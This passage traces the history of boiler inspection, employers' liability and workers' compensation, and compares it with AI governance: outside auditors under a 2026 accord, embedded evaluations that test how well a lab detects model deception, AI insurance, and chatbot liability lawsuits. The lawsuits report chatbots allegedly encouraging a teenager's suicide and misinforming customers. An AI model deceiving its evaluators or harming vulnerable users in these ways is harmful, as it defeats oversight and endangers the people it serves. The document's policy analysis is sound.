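From 1875 the Trades Union Congress campaigned for certificates for the people who tended boilers. It blamed explosions mainly on misuse, which an inspector's occasional visit would not prevent. The unions claimed that employers opposed certificates because they feared higher wages, and that insurers feared selling fewer policies.

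An explosion at Batley then killed sixteen people and did £3,000 of damage. Hugh Mason, a millowner who had succeeded Fairbairn as president of the Manchester association, put forward the bill that became the Boiler Explosions Act 1882, with the support of two trade-unionist MPs. The Act required that the Board of Trade be notified of explosions and allowed it to investigate them even if nobody had died. It did not require inspections or certificates. The unions accepted it partly because an official finding of neglect could help an injured worker sue.

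Deaths from boiler explosions averaged 71 a year in the 1860s, 51 in 1878–1881 and 31 in 1882–1885. The Act probably deserves little credit for this decline. Bartrip dates it from about 1870, when steam use was growing quickly. Between 1878–1881 and 1882–1885 the number of explosions fell only from about 43 a year to 39, so most of the drop in deaths came from fewer deaths per explosion. Boilers had also improved. Makers began replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel in 1865, and machine riveting became normal in the 1870s. The Board's annual reports described individual explosions but offered few general lessons.

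The private bodies helped defeat several bills for compulsory inspection in the 1880s. In 1901 Parliament required owners of factory boilers to have a competent person examine each one at least once every fourteen months. Insurers' engineers could do this work, so the result was close to what Rawlinson had recommended 35 years earlier.

### American boiler insurance and the 1915 code

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance as a single service. It spent much of its premium income on inspections, which were what many customers wanted. From 1867 it published a magazine, *The Locomotive*, which reported explosions and their causes so that other engineers could learn from accidents that British inquests were leaving unexplained.

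Owners could still choose not to insure, and inspectors could disagree about what was safe. In 1905 a boiler explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Two years later the state set up a Board of Boiler Rules, whose members represented boiler makers, users, insurers and operating engineers. Ohio adopted its own rules in 1911. Differing state rules were a nuisance for manufacturers, who wanted to sell the same boiler everywhere.

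The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private professional body, began work on a common code in 1911 and published it in 1915. One of its central rules was a formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler shell could work:

P = (TS × t × E) ÷ (R × FS)

Here TS is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the solid plate's, and R is the inside radius of the shell. FS is the factor of safety, which was 5 for a new boiler. For a boiler with half-inch plate, a steel strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a joint 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches, the limit is (55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (30 × 5), or about 147 pounds per square inch. Any two inspectors who measured this boiler correctly would get the same answer, and an owner could not get a higher limit by changing insurer.

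The engineers had no power to enforce their code, but states and cities wrote it into law. Many let insurers' inspectors examine boilers if the inspectors had passed a state test. In 1919 the states' chief inspectors formed a national board to make these qualifications uniform. Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades, although better steel and welding also helped.

British and American experience suggests that private inspection is worth relying on when four conditions are met. The inspecting body must stand to lose enough money from a missed fault to justify a careful inspection. Inspection must also reach careless owners, which in practice took a law. Inspectors need a common technical standard, and someone independent must investigate failures so that the standard improves. The Manchester association met none of these conditions in 1855. American insurers came much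 closer to meeting them once states had adopted the boiler code.

### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

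The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". Fairbairn's approach was similar, but he hoped to make legislation unnecessary. According to the Accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

In December the companies agreed the following dates with the government, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

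| Date | What each company agreed to do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They are also due to be in place a month before the minimum standards. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes those standards as "internal", so an auditor may be checking a company against rules the company wrote. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards, which could eventually produce something like the boiler code.

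An AI code would be harder to write than a boiler code. Nobody has a formula for how safe a model is, and Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A boiler's plates wear slowly between inspections, but a developer can replace a model soon after an audit. Auditors could still agree on narrower matters first, such as which tests to run, how much access they need and which changes to a model require a new audit.

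Each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI audits, so it would gain from stricter requirements, but her examples are realistic. An auditor could accept a narrow assignment or assess controls it had helped design, and customers could mistake its favourable report for approval of the whole system.

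OpenAI has already started a trial of outside assessment. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff work at OpenAI's offices and examine how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce plans to report to the public as well as to OpenAI, whereas the Manchester association sent its report only to the boiler's owner and kept a copy in its own files.

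The trial is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in September, when he promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it plausibly satisfies the Accord but not Altman's promise. He also considers the four organisations credible and the work valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to allow it.

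Critics doubt that such evaluators can be independent. Anthropic has promised ongoing, employee-like access to a team such as METR. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies.

The evaluators have written their own independence standard, AEF-1, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard overlooks recent employment at a developer and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report to get invited back. Refusing fees wouldn't remove every conflict either, because a charity that funds an evaluator may have donors with stakes in AI companies.

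A British boiler owner could dismiss a strict inspector. The American boiler laws gave owners less reason to do this, because they still needed an inspection from someone else, to the same standard. An AI law could likewise require an audit by an approved body. It could also require a developer that changes auditors to give the regulator the previous auditor's findings. Having the regulator assign the auditor would go further, because the auditor could no longer hope to win repeat business by pleasing the developer.

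The Accord covers six developers but not the many businesses that use their models, unless those businesses have also signed it. New York City's audit law for automated hiring tools covers deployers, but Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it leaves them wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. Still, as with the boilers, the firms that most need inspection may be the least likely to arrange it.

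None of the Accord's four layers provides for a public investigation after an audited system fails. Even the weak Act of 1882 gave the Board of Trade the power to investigate boiler explosions. Investigating a failed system could show whether its auditor missed the fault, reported it and was ignored, or was never allowed to look for it.

### What AI insurers cover and exclude

If an inspection misses a dangerous fault, an insurer has to pay, at least up to the limit of its policy, but an auditor hired under the Accord does not. The closest modern equivalent to Hartford is probably the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which combines insurance for AI agents with a technical standard, AIUC-1. Desai describes a joint scheme between AIUC and an American accountants' body that adds AIUC-1 certification to an ordinary audit of a company's security controls. The scheme retests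 agents every quarter, which partly addresses the problem of systems that change after an audit.

Another specialist, Armilla, began offering policies through the Lloyd's insurance market in 2025. It assesses an AI system before insuring it, and the policy covers legal claims that arise when the system performs worse than the assessment indicated it would. For example, a customer-service chatbot's accuracy might fall from 95% at the assessment to 85% a year later. Covering such declines gives Armilla a reason to measure performance carefully at the start. But the policy might not cover claims over a chatbot that was already unreliable when assessed and did not get worse.

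Ordinary business insurance, by contrast, is starting to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest allows an insurer not to pay under a general liability policy when generative AI causes an injury, damages property or defames someone. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms, which applies to almost any use of AI. Other policies do not mention AI, so a deployer may not find out whether it is covered until after it makes a claim.

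An exclusion leaves the loss with the business, which may make it more careful if it expects victims to sue and has the money to pay them. But then no insurer has a reason to inspect the system.

Cover for very large losses has the same weakness as the £100 boiler policy. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage and buys $10 million of insurance. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $10,000, which is too little to fund a serious examination of an advanced model. A law could require much higher limits, but insurers would then have to price the risk without anything like the record of 904 explosions that the select committee had in 1870.

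## Injured workers' claims in court

The trade unions that accepted the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 hoped it would help injured workers to sue. Under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, an injured worker had to prove that the employer had been negligent. Even then, the employer could use three defences to avoid paying.

### What the worker had to prove

Employers had to take due care, which meant hiring competent people, providing safe premises and equipment, and warning workers of dangers. Nineteenth-century judges never defined due care exactly. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, give the version that economists later drew from the American judge Learned Hand. An employer is negligent if

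B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose a guard costs $30 a year and removes a one in 100 yearly risk of an injury costing $5,000. The expected loss is $50 a year, so an employer who does without the guard is negligent. If the guard costs $80, he is not, and the injured worker bears the whole loss.

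The worker also had to prove that the negligence had caused the injury. The employer could then reply with any of these defences:

| Defence | What the employer argued | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common employment (the fellow-servant rule) | Another worker caused the accident | A roof falls on a miner because a colleague propped it badly |
| Assumption of risk | The danger was a normal part of the job, or the worker knew of it and accepted it | A steeplejack trips and falls from a steeple |
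| Contributory negligence | The worker's own carelessness helped to cause the accident | A motorman takes a bend too fast and hits a wall |

If Luke Carter's family had sued at common law over his death on the mill shaft in 1855, the owner could have used all three defences by blaming the colleague who was helping Carter, arguing that Carter knew the shaft was moving, and citing the inquest jury's view that Carter's own conduct had caused his death. Before 1846 the family could not have sued at all, because English common law allowed no damages for a death.

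### The butcher's van

In 1836 a Lincolnshire jury awarded £100 to a butcher's servant named Priestley, who had broken his thigh when his employer's overloaded van collapsed. The Court of Exchequer overturned the award in *Priestley v Fowler* (1837). Priestley's lawyers had compared him to a coach passenger, who could sue if the coach was unsafe. Lord Abinger, the presiding judge, replied that a passenger had paid to travel safely and could not know how the coach had been loaded, whereas a servant was on the premises and could see for himself.

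Both sides agreed that no servant had brought such a claim before, so Abinger considered where it might lead. If a master were liable for a servant's injury by his van, he would also have to compensate a footman hurt because the coachman was drunk, or a servant who slept in a bed the chambermaid had left damp. Abinger thought this absurd. He added that a servant could refuse dangerous work and usually understood the danger as well as his master did, and that the prospect of damages would make servants less careful.

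These arguments were more convincing for a household or a butcher's shop than for a mill, where a worker could not inspect the boiler or choose who tended it. Abinger also said little about fellow workers as a separate class. In *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort*, Stein (2003) reads the case as a failed attempt to establish that masters owed their servants a duty of care, and traces common employment to a later railway case, *Hutchinson v York*. But judges still cited Priestley's case for the doctrine. According to Barrett and Lewis's *Is the Employers' Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Act 1969 Fit for Purpose?*, Priestley had to pay the costs of the case and went to a debtors' prison, while his employer went bankrupt.

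### The railway switch

The American version came five years later, in *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842). Farwell drove a locomotive for two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. In October 1837, a switchman named Whitcomb left a switch in the wrong position, the train derailed, and a wheel crushed Farwell's right hand. The railway denied that Whitcomb had been careless, but both sides agreed to treat him as careless so that the court could decide the point of law.

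Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts accepted that a railway had to pay when its servant's carelessness injured a stranger, but Farwell was an employee, so his contract governed his rights. It contained no promise to compensate him for a colleague's mistakes, and Shaw refused to imply one. He reasoned that a worker accepts the ordinary risks of a job, including careless colleagues, and that his wage reflects them. Shaw also thought the rule would prevent accidents, because workers could watch each other, report bad conduct and leave if the employer did nothing.

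Farwell's lawyers argued that a driver can't supervise a switchman miles down the line, and proposed limiting the rule to people who worked in the same department. Shaw objected that no court could say where one department ended. Two men at different fires in a blacksmith's shop might work independently a few feet apart, while men making a single rope might be hundreds of feet apart and out of earshot. He added that the rule rested mainly on the contract and did not depend on whether a worker could protect himself.

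Shaw then imagined that one company owned the track and another ran the trains. He thought a driver hurt by the track company's switchman might well be able to sue that company. Farwell would have faced the same danger under that arrangement and had no more control over Whitcomb, so his right to damages depended on how the owners had organised the business.

### What families received

Most claims never reached a judge. In Minnesota in 1909–1910, families and employers settled 89% of fatal cases without the courts. In the early twentieth century, commissions in several American states therefore collected lists of accidents with whatever the employer had paid for each, a more useful record than court reports.

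In his own survey of workers' compensation, Fishback concludes that about half the families of workers killed received anything, and that the average payment to those families was around one year's income. The eight samples that he and Kantor assembled agree closely. On average, 44.5% of families got nothing, and the mean payment, counting those zeros, was 0.56 of a year's earnings. Dividing 0.56 by the 55.5% who were paid gives 1.01 years. The averages hide wide differences, as four of the samples show:

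| Share of families receiving | Nothing | Up to one year's earnings | One to four years' | More than four years' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, 1906–1907 | 26.1% | 59.4% | 13.9% | 0.6% |
| Illinois coal mines, 1909 | 67.9% | 24.1% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Minnesota, 1909–1910 | 24.4% | 42.3% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Pennsylvania, 1914 | 53.1% | 37.5% | 8.5% | 0.8% |

The size of the payments is stronger evidence that the system was failing by its own standards than the number of families who got nothing. Surveys of the period attributed fewer than half of all accidents to employers, so the law, strictly applied, might have left even more families with nothing. But a dead worker's future wages were worth ten to twenty times his annual earnings, and a family with a good claim should have received something near that. Almost none did. In the 1914 Pennsylvania sample, two-thirds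 of families had expenses from the accident that exceeded what the employer paid.

Injured workers who survived sometimes did better. In Kansas City in 1916, workers with permanent partial disabilities who received any payment got, on average, nearly 2.3 times their reported lost wages and medical costs. But 29% of all the workers with such disabilities got nothing. Many samples also relied on employers to report the accidents.

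Most families could not afford to hold out in court for full compensation. Lawyers who worked for a share of the winnings took 25 to 40%, according to *The Irony of Reform* (Fishback 2006), and a final decision could take four years. The witnesses often worked for the defendant. Families told Mary Conyngton, a federal researcher in Pennsylvania, that they saw no use in making an enemy of a powerful employer.

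The law still influenced settlements. The Stonega coal company in Virginia paid all 52 injured workers whose claims its lawyers thought it might lose. It also paid many others, perhaps to keep good workers or avoid the nuisance of a lawsuit. In Minnesota, a dead worker's family received about $1,100 more when investigators blamed the employer's negligence. A strong claim therefore helped a family bargain, but an employer able to wait could still settle it cheaply.

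### Why the rules were so narrow

The legal historian Lawrence Friedman argued that the courts were subsidising industry. In his view, judges knew that making firms pay for every accident would stunt their growth, so they left victims to bear much of the cost.

Gary Schwartz tested the idea that courts protected young industries by reading every nineteenth-century opinion on accidental injury and other civil wrongs from the supreme courts of California and New Hampshire. Rabin (2002), in *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*, reports his finding that judges in both states generally made businesses pay for injuries caused by carelessness and were reluctant to throw out a claim because the victim had been careless too. These findings count against the idea, but Schwartz accepted that injured workers were a conspicuous exception.

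He later suggested that judges sympathised with sailors as poor men and with railway passengers as people like themselves, but felt little for railway workers. Rabin finds this strained, because a railway worker run down in the street would have had the same rights as any other pedestrian. The judges' feelings about his class therefore can't explain why he lost those rights at work. Rabin thinks judges saw the workplace as a matter of contract, which fits Shaw's imaginary case of the two companies. Rabin also warns that court opinions don't record the claims that people never brought because the law so plainly barred them.

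Shaw argued from contract, but he could as easily have implied a promise by the railway to run its switches carefully. *Victorian Tort Liability for Workplace Injuries* suggests that English judges preferred the reading that denied liability because they believed in political economy, the free-market economics of their day. They applied it even where House of Lords precedent supported some liability. Shaw's claim that wages already reflected the danger follows the same thinking, and it was partly true. Fishback finds that dangerous jobs did pay somewhat more, but that workers had few opportunities to buy accident insurance with the extra money.

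The evidence against a general subsidy is good, but whatever the judges intended, the narrow rules affected workers much as a subsidy would have.

### The Employers' Liability Act 1880

In 1876 the MP Alexander Macdonald introduced a bill, drafted by the Trades Union Congress, to abolish the doctrine of common employment. It failed, but it led to a select committee and then to the Employers' Liability Act 1880. The Act let a worker sue when an injury resulted from defective machinery that the employer or his staff had carelessly left unrepaired, or from the negligence of a supervisor or of someone whose orders the worker had to obey. It also covered negligence by railway staff in charge of signals, points or trains, so a British worker injured in the same way as Farwell could now sue.

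Workers still could not claim for injuries caused by an ordinary workmate's mistake, such as when a repairman was hurt because another worker had started his machine. The Act also left the other two defences in place, capped damages at three years' earnings and normally required notice of the injury within six weeks. The claim ended if the employer died before judgment.

Employers soon found a way to avoid liability under the Act. In 1882 the High Court held, in *Griffiths v Earl of Dudley*, that a worker could give up his rights under it by contract. The earl's colliers had agreed to rely on an accident fund to which he contributed, and the agreement also barred their widows from suing. Such funds could pay quickly and without proof of fault, but a man who needed work would have found it hard to refuse the terms.

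The Liberal government tried to ban contracting out in an 1893 bill. The House of Lords amended the bill to allow it where enough workers agreed. According to Hansard, one opponent told the Commons that the change would "challenge and invite employers" to take their workers outside the law. The government dropped the bill in 1894 rather than accept the amendment.

### A claim for breach of the fencing duty

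The second repair came from the courts. A boy at the Dowlais Iron Works in Wales operated a steam winch. Somebody had removed the guard from its cogwheels, and nobody replaced it in the six months he worked there. The cogs caught his right arm, and surgeons had to amputate the forearm.

The Factory Acts required employers to fence cogs and set a fine for failing to do so. In *Groves v Lord Wimborne* (1898), the Court of Appeal rejected the employer's argument that the fine was the only penalty. Lord Justice A. L. Smith said that Parliament had passed the Act to protect factory workers, so a worker injured by a breach could sue unless the Act showed otherwise. Lord Justice Rigby pointed out that the fine could never exceed £100, even for a death, and that the Home Secretary did not have to give the victim any of it. He thought it "monstrous" to suppose that Parliament had meant this to be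 a maimed worker's only compensation.

The missing guard was enough for the boy's claim to succeed, without proof that anyone had been careless. Common employment was no defence to a breach of the employer's own statutory duty. The ruling also gave employers a much stronger reason to obey the law. Inspectors rarely prosecuted, but now any worker injured at an unfenced machine could enforce the rule himself by suing for full damages, and he had the most to gain from doing so.

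The remedy covered only injuries from hazards that Parliament had regulated, and workers still had to pay for a lawsuit. Contributory negligence also remained a defence, and it could defeat the whole claim until Parliament allowed courts to divide the blame in 1945.

Courts dismantled the other defences slowly. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a crane was swinging stones over a man at work when one fell on him. The House of Lords held that knowing about a danger was not the same as agreeing to bear it. In 1937 the Lords ruled that employers could not delegate their duty to provide competent staff, proper equipment and a safe system of work. Barrett and Lewis call this the fatal blow to common employment, a century after Priestley lost his case.

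### Fault and defects in AI claims

Somebody injured by an AI system today may first have to persuade a court that the law recognises the claim, as Priestley had to. American product liability law is mostly state law and developed around physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech, a defence that was not available to millowners. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage. She allowed product liability claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

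The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products put on the market after that date. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

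Suppose a hospital uses AI software to sort referral letters, and the software marks an urgent letter as routine, so a patient's cancer treatment starts months late. One missed letter may not prove a defect, since human staff miss letters too, and the developer holds the evidence about the software's error rate. If the patient's claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions. Courts gave no such help to a millworker whose only witnesses depended on the defendant for their wages.

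The EU directive also contains a weaker version of the Groves rule. If a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. The developer can contest this presumption, whereas Groves's employer could not argue that his unguarded cogs were safe. The presumption also requires a safety rule that already applies, and the postponed parts of the AI Act do not apply yet.

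Under the directive, a developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence resembles Abinger's statement that a master had to protect his servant only as far as his own knowledge and judgement allowed, but its test is stricter because it depends on what experts anywhere could have known. It could still matter a great deal for AI systems, whose failures often surprise their developers.

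The EU directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data. It does not compensate a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system.

### When somebody else is to blame

The hospital may also have been at fault, perhaps because it ignored the developer's instructions and gave the software badly scanned letters. The patient would then have to prove that this caused the error. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts presume this causal link in many cases. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Claims against deployers, who are in much the same position as the millowner, therefore still depend on each country's ordinary law of negligence.

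A developer that blames the deployer is arguing, much as employers did when they invoked common employment, that somebody else in the same operation made the mistake. Under the new EU rules this does not reduce what the developer owes the victim, though the developer may be able to recover part of the money from the deployer. American courts often divide the damages. In August 2025 a Florida jury decided a case in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured Dillon Angulo after the driver bent down to look for his phone. The jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla, so Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

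In 1842, the doctrine of common employment barred a worker's claim against an employer if a fellow worker's carelessness caused the injury. It applied only to people who worked for the same employer. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so it would not have barred their claim. Even Shaw would have let a stranger sue the railway for its switchman's negligence.

Deployers have also tried to blame the machine. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity and responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. Farwell could, in theory, have sued Whitcomb, but nobody can sue a chatbot, and it has no money to pay damages.

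### The user's conduct and the company's terms

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had encouraged him and that the company had released it without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied in November that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused the harm. It said he had broken its terms, which required a parent's consent for users under eighteen and banned use for self-harm, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

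Blaming the user for misuse is close to contributory negligence, but most American states now reduce damages in proportion to the victim's fault instead of dismissing the claim. The EU directive allows a court to reduce or refuse damages. This defense is also weaker when the misuse was foreseeable. The factory commissioners of 1833 made the same point about careless children, and a safeguard against self-harm exists for people who are at risk.

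Warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes work more like assumption of risk. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that somebody had accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader who had seen its warnings would not take the answer as fact. She also found no proof of negligence or loss. But the warnings had gone to the journalist, and Walters had never agreed to run the risk. Shaw at least relied on a bargain that the injured man had made himself. This difference matters less in defamation, which depends on what readers believe, than it would if a patient's claim failed because a doctor had been warned.

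Terms of service can also restrict injured users' claims, much as contracts took colliers outside the 1880 Act. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate committee that Character.AI had tried to force her family's claim into private arbitration under terms her son had accepted at fifteen. She said it had also argued that its liability was limited to $100, but the company denied asserting that limit. American courts decide case by case whether such terms bind a user, particularly a child. The EU directive forbids companies to limit their liability to injured people by contract, and the 1893 bill would have placed a similar ban on employers.

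Earl Dudley's colliers got an accident fund in return for giving up their rights, while chatbot users usually get only access to the service. The hospital patient has accepted no terms, so the developer can't hold her to any, although its contract with the hospital may decide whether the developer or the hospital finally pays.

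## Compensation without proof of fault

In the 1890s, an injured British worker who sued at common law still had to prove that his employer had been careless and overcome the three defences. The UK Parliament's *Workmen's Compensation Act 1897* gave workers in the more dangerous trades an alternative. The employer had to compensate them for any accident "arising out of and in the course of the employment", even if the injured worker was at fault or nobody was. The employer owed nothing if he could prove the worker's "serious and wilful misconduct", or if the worker was back on full wages within two weeks.

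### The bargain of 1897

The payments were certain but small. The Fabian Society's *The Workmen's Compensation Act* (1901), a penny guide for workers, lists the amounts. A family that had depended entirely on a dead worker's wages received three years' earnings, with a minimum of £150 and a maximum of £300. A disabled worker received half his average wage from the third week, up to £1 a week, so he bore at least half the loss.

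Luke Carter's family would have had a poor chance in court after his death on the mill shaft in 1855. Under the 1897 Act, they would have needed to show only that an accident killed him while he was doing his job, and that they had depended on his wages. It would not have mattered that a colleague was helping him, or that the inquest jury blamed Carter.

British workers could still sue if the employer had been negligent, but they could not collect both damages and compensation. The Fabian Society advised against suing unless the employer or foreman was clearly to blame and the worker earned at least £2 10s a week, since only better-paid workers lost much from the limits on compensation. A worker who sued and lost could ask the judge to award compensation instead, though the judge could deduct the cost of the failed lawsuit from the award. Barrett and Lewis note that compensation claims outnumbered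 common law claims.

Lawyers now argued about where a job began and ended. A railway ticket collector finished taking tickets, then stepped onto the footboard of a moving train to talk to a young woman he knew, and fell to his death. The Court of Appeal held that his relatives could claim nothing because he was no longer doing his work. It also rejected a claim by a boy at a pottery who was injured when he tried to clean a machine while its operator was away. His job was to make balls of clay, and his employer had forbidden him to touch the machine. The factory commissioners of 1833 had expected children to do such things, but the boy had to bear the loss himself.

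The 1897 Act left out seamen, domestic servants, shop assistants and people in small workshops. It covered builders mainly when they worked on buildings more than thirty feet high. Farm workers were not covered until July 1901.

Payment also depended on the employer having the money. While debating the bill, Parliament rejected a proposal to make employers contribute to a trade insurance fund. If an insured employer went bankrupt, the injured worker had first claim on the insurance money, but the Act did not require employers to insure. Parliament did not make employers in general insure against injury claims until 1969.

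Many Liberals had preferred to expand workers' right to sue for unlimited damages. They believed this would prevent more accidents, because with fixed payments an employer knew in advance the most that an accident could cost him.

### Why American employers, unions and insurers agreed

American employers had more reason than British ones to want change. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reports that the number of states that had limited at least one of the three defences outside the railways rose from seven in 1900 to 23 in 1911. State supreme courts heard 154 cases about workplace accidents not involving trains in 1900, and 490 in 1911. Most injured workers still received little, but employers could no longer predict which case would end in a large award.

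Employers could not solve this problem by private agreement, because only a statute could make an exchange of benefits for the right to sue binding. English judges had let Earl Dudley's colliers sign away their right to sue, but American courts generally refused to enforce such contracts, and 28 states had laws against them. An employer could offer accident benefits from a company fund, but a worker with a strong case could turn down the money and sue. The employer would then pay workers who would have lost in court and still face suits from those likely to win.

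Unions had spent years trying to abolish the defences one at a time, but by about 1910 they were dissatisfied with the results and turned to compensation. They wanted legislatures to set the benefits because they expected to get more that way than by bargaining with each employer. Insurers supported the laws as long as the state did not take over the insurance business. Between 1911 and 1920 their annual premiums for workers' compensation rose from nothing to $114 million, far more than the estimated $41.5 million they lost in liability insurance.

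In Minnesota, the employers' association, the state labour federation and the bar association met in January 1909 and jointly asked for a commission to draft a compensation law, according to Kantor and Fishback's *How Minnesota Adopted Workers' Compensation*. The labour representative, William McEwen, warned his own side that "you must never kill the goose that lays the golden egg". The commission then split over the details. George Gillette, for the employers, wanted workers to pay a fifth of the insurance cost and wanted an employer's total liability per accident limited to $50,000. The bill failed in 1911, partly because unions thought the benefits too low, and Minnesota had no compensation law until 1913.

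### *Ives* and the constitutional objection

New York passed the first general American compensation law in 1910, on the advice of a commission whose members included Crystal Eastman. The law was compulsory in eight dangerous trades. The state's highest court struck it down on 24 March 1911 in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co*. Judge Werner (1911) praised the commission's work and accepted that its economic argument might be sound. He agreed that the legislature could abolish the fellow-servant and contributory negligence defences, but held that it could not make a blameless employer pay, because that was "taking the property of A and giving it to B".

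The state replied that it had power to protect workers' safety. Werner agreed, and cited the duty to guard machinery as a proper use of that power. But he thought the compensation law did nothing for safety because it did not require employers to do anything differently. He treated the payment purely as a transfer of money and gave no weight to the possibility that employers who had to pay for accidents would try to prevent them.

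The next day, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York City killed 146 people.

Most other states avoided the constitutional problem by letting employers choose whether to join the compensation system. Those who stayed out lost the three defences, so refusal was risky. New York amended its constitution and passed another compulsory law in 1913. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that law in March 1917 in *New York Central R. Co. v. White*. The justices held that a state could set aside the old fault rules, at least if it replaced them with a reasonably just substitute. They also held that it could require employers to insure or prove they could pay, a protection missing from Britain's 1897 Act.

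### What a death cost the employer

Under most American laws, an injured worker received up to two-thirds of his wage after a waiting period and usually lost his right to sue for negligence. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, the family of a dead worker on the national average wage of $14.83 a week received $6.67 a week for nearly six years, plus $100 for the funeral. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, value these benefits at $1,840 when payments began, or about two and a half years' earnings. Some states paid more than five years' earnings and others only about two.

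An employer's expected cost is the chance of each type of injury multiplied by what he pays for it, added together:

E = p₁B₁ + p₂B₂ + p₃B₃ + …

Here each p is the yearly chance of one type of injury and each B is the payment for it. An imaginary plant with 1,000 workers would average 1.895 deaths a year at the Oregon manufacturing rate that Fishback and Kantor use. Under negligence law, the average payment for a death was about half a year's earnings, or roughly $370, including the families who got nothing.

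| | Negligence law | New Jersey's 1911 law |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment for a death | $370 | $1,840 |
| Expected cost of deaths per year | about $700 | about $3,490 |
| Yearly saving from a guard that halves deaths | about $350 | about $1,740 |

A guard costing $1,000 a year would lose the owner money under negligence law but save him money under compensation. The example is only illustrative, since few real guards would halve all the deaths in a plant. It also assumes that the owner pays for each death directly, not through an insurer.

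Even $1,740 was far less than the guard was worth. The guard would prevent almost one death a year, and each death cost ten to twenty years of wages, or about $7,400 to $14,800. The owner would therefore still reject a guard that cost $3,000 a year, even though it would preserve more than twice that in wages.

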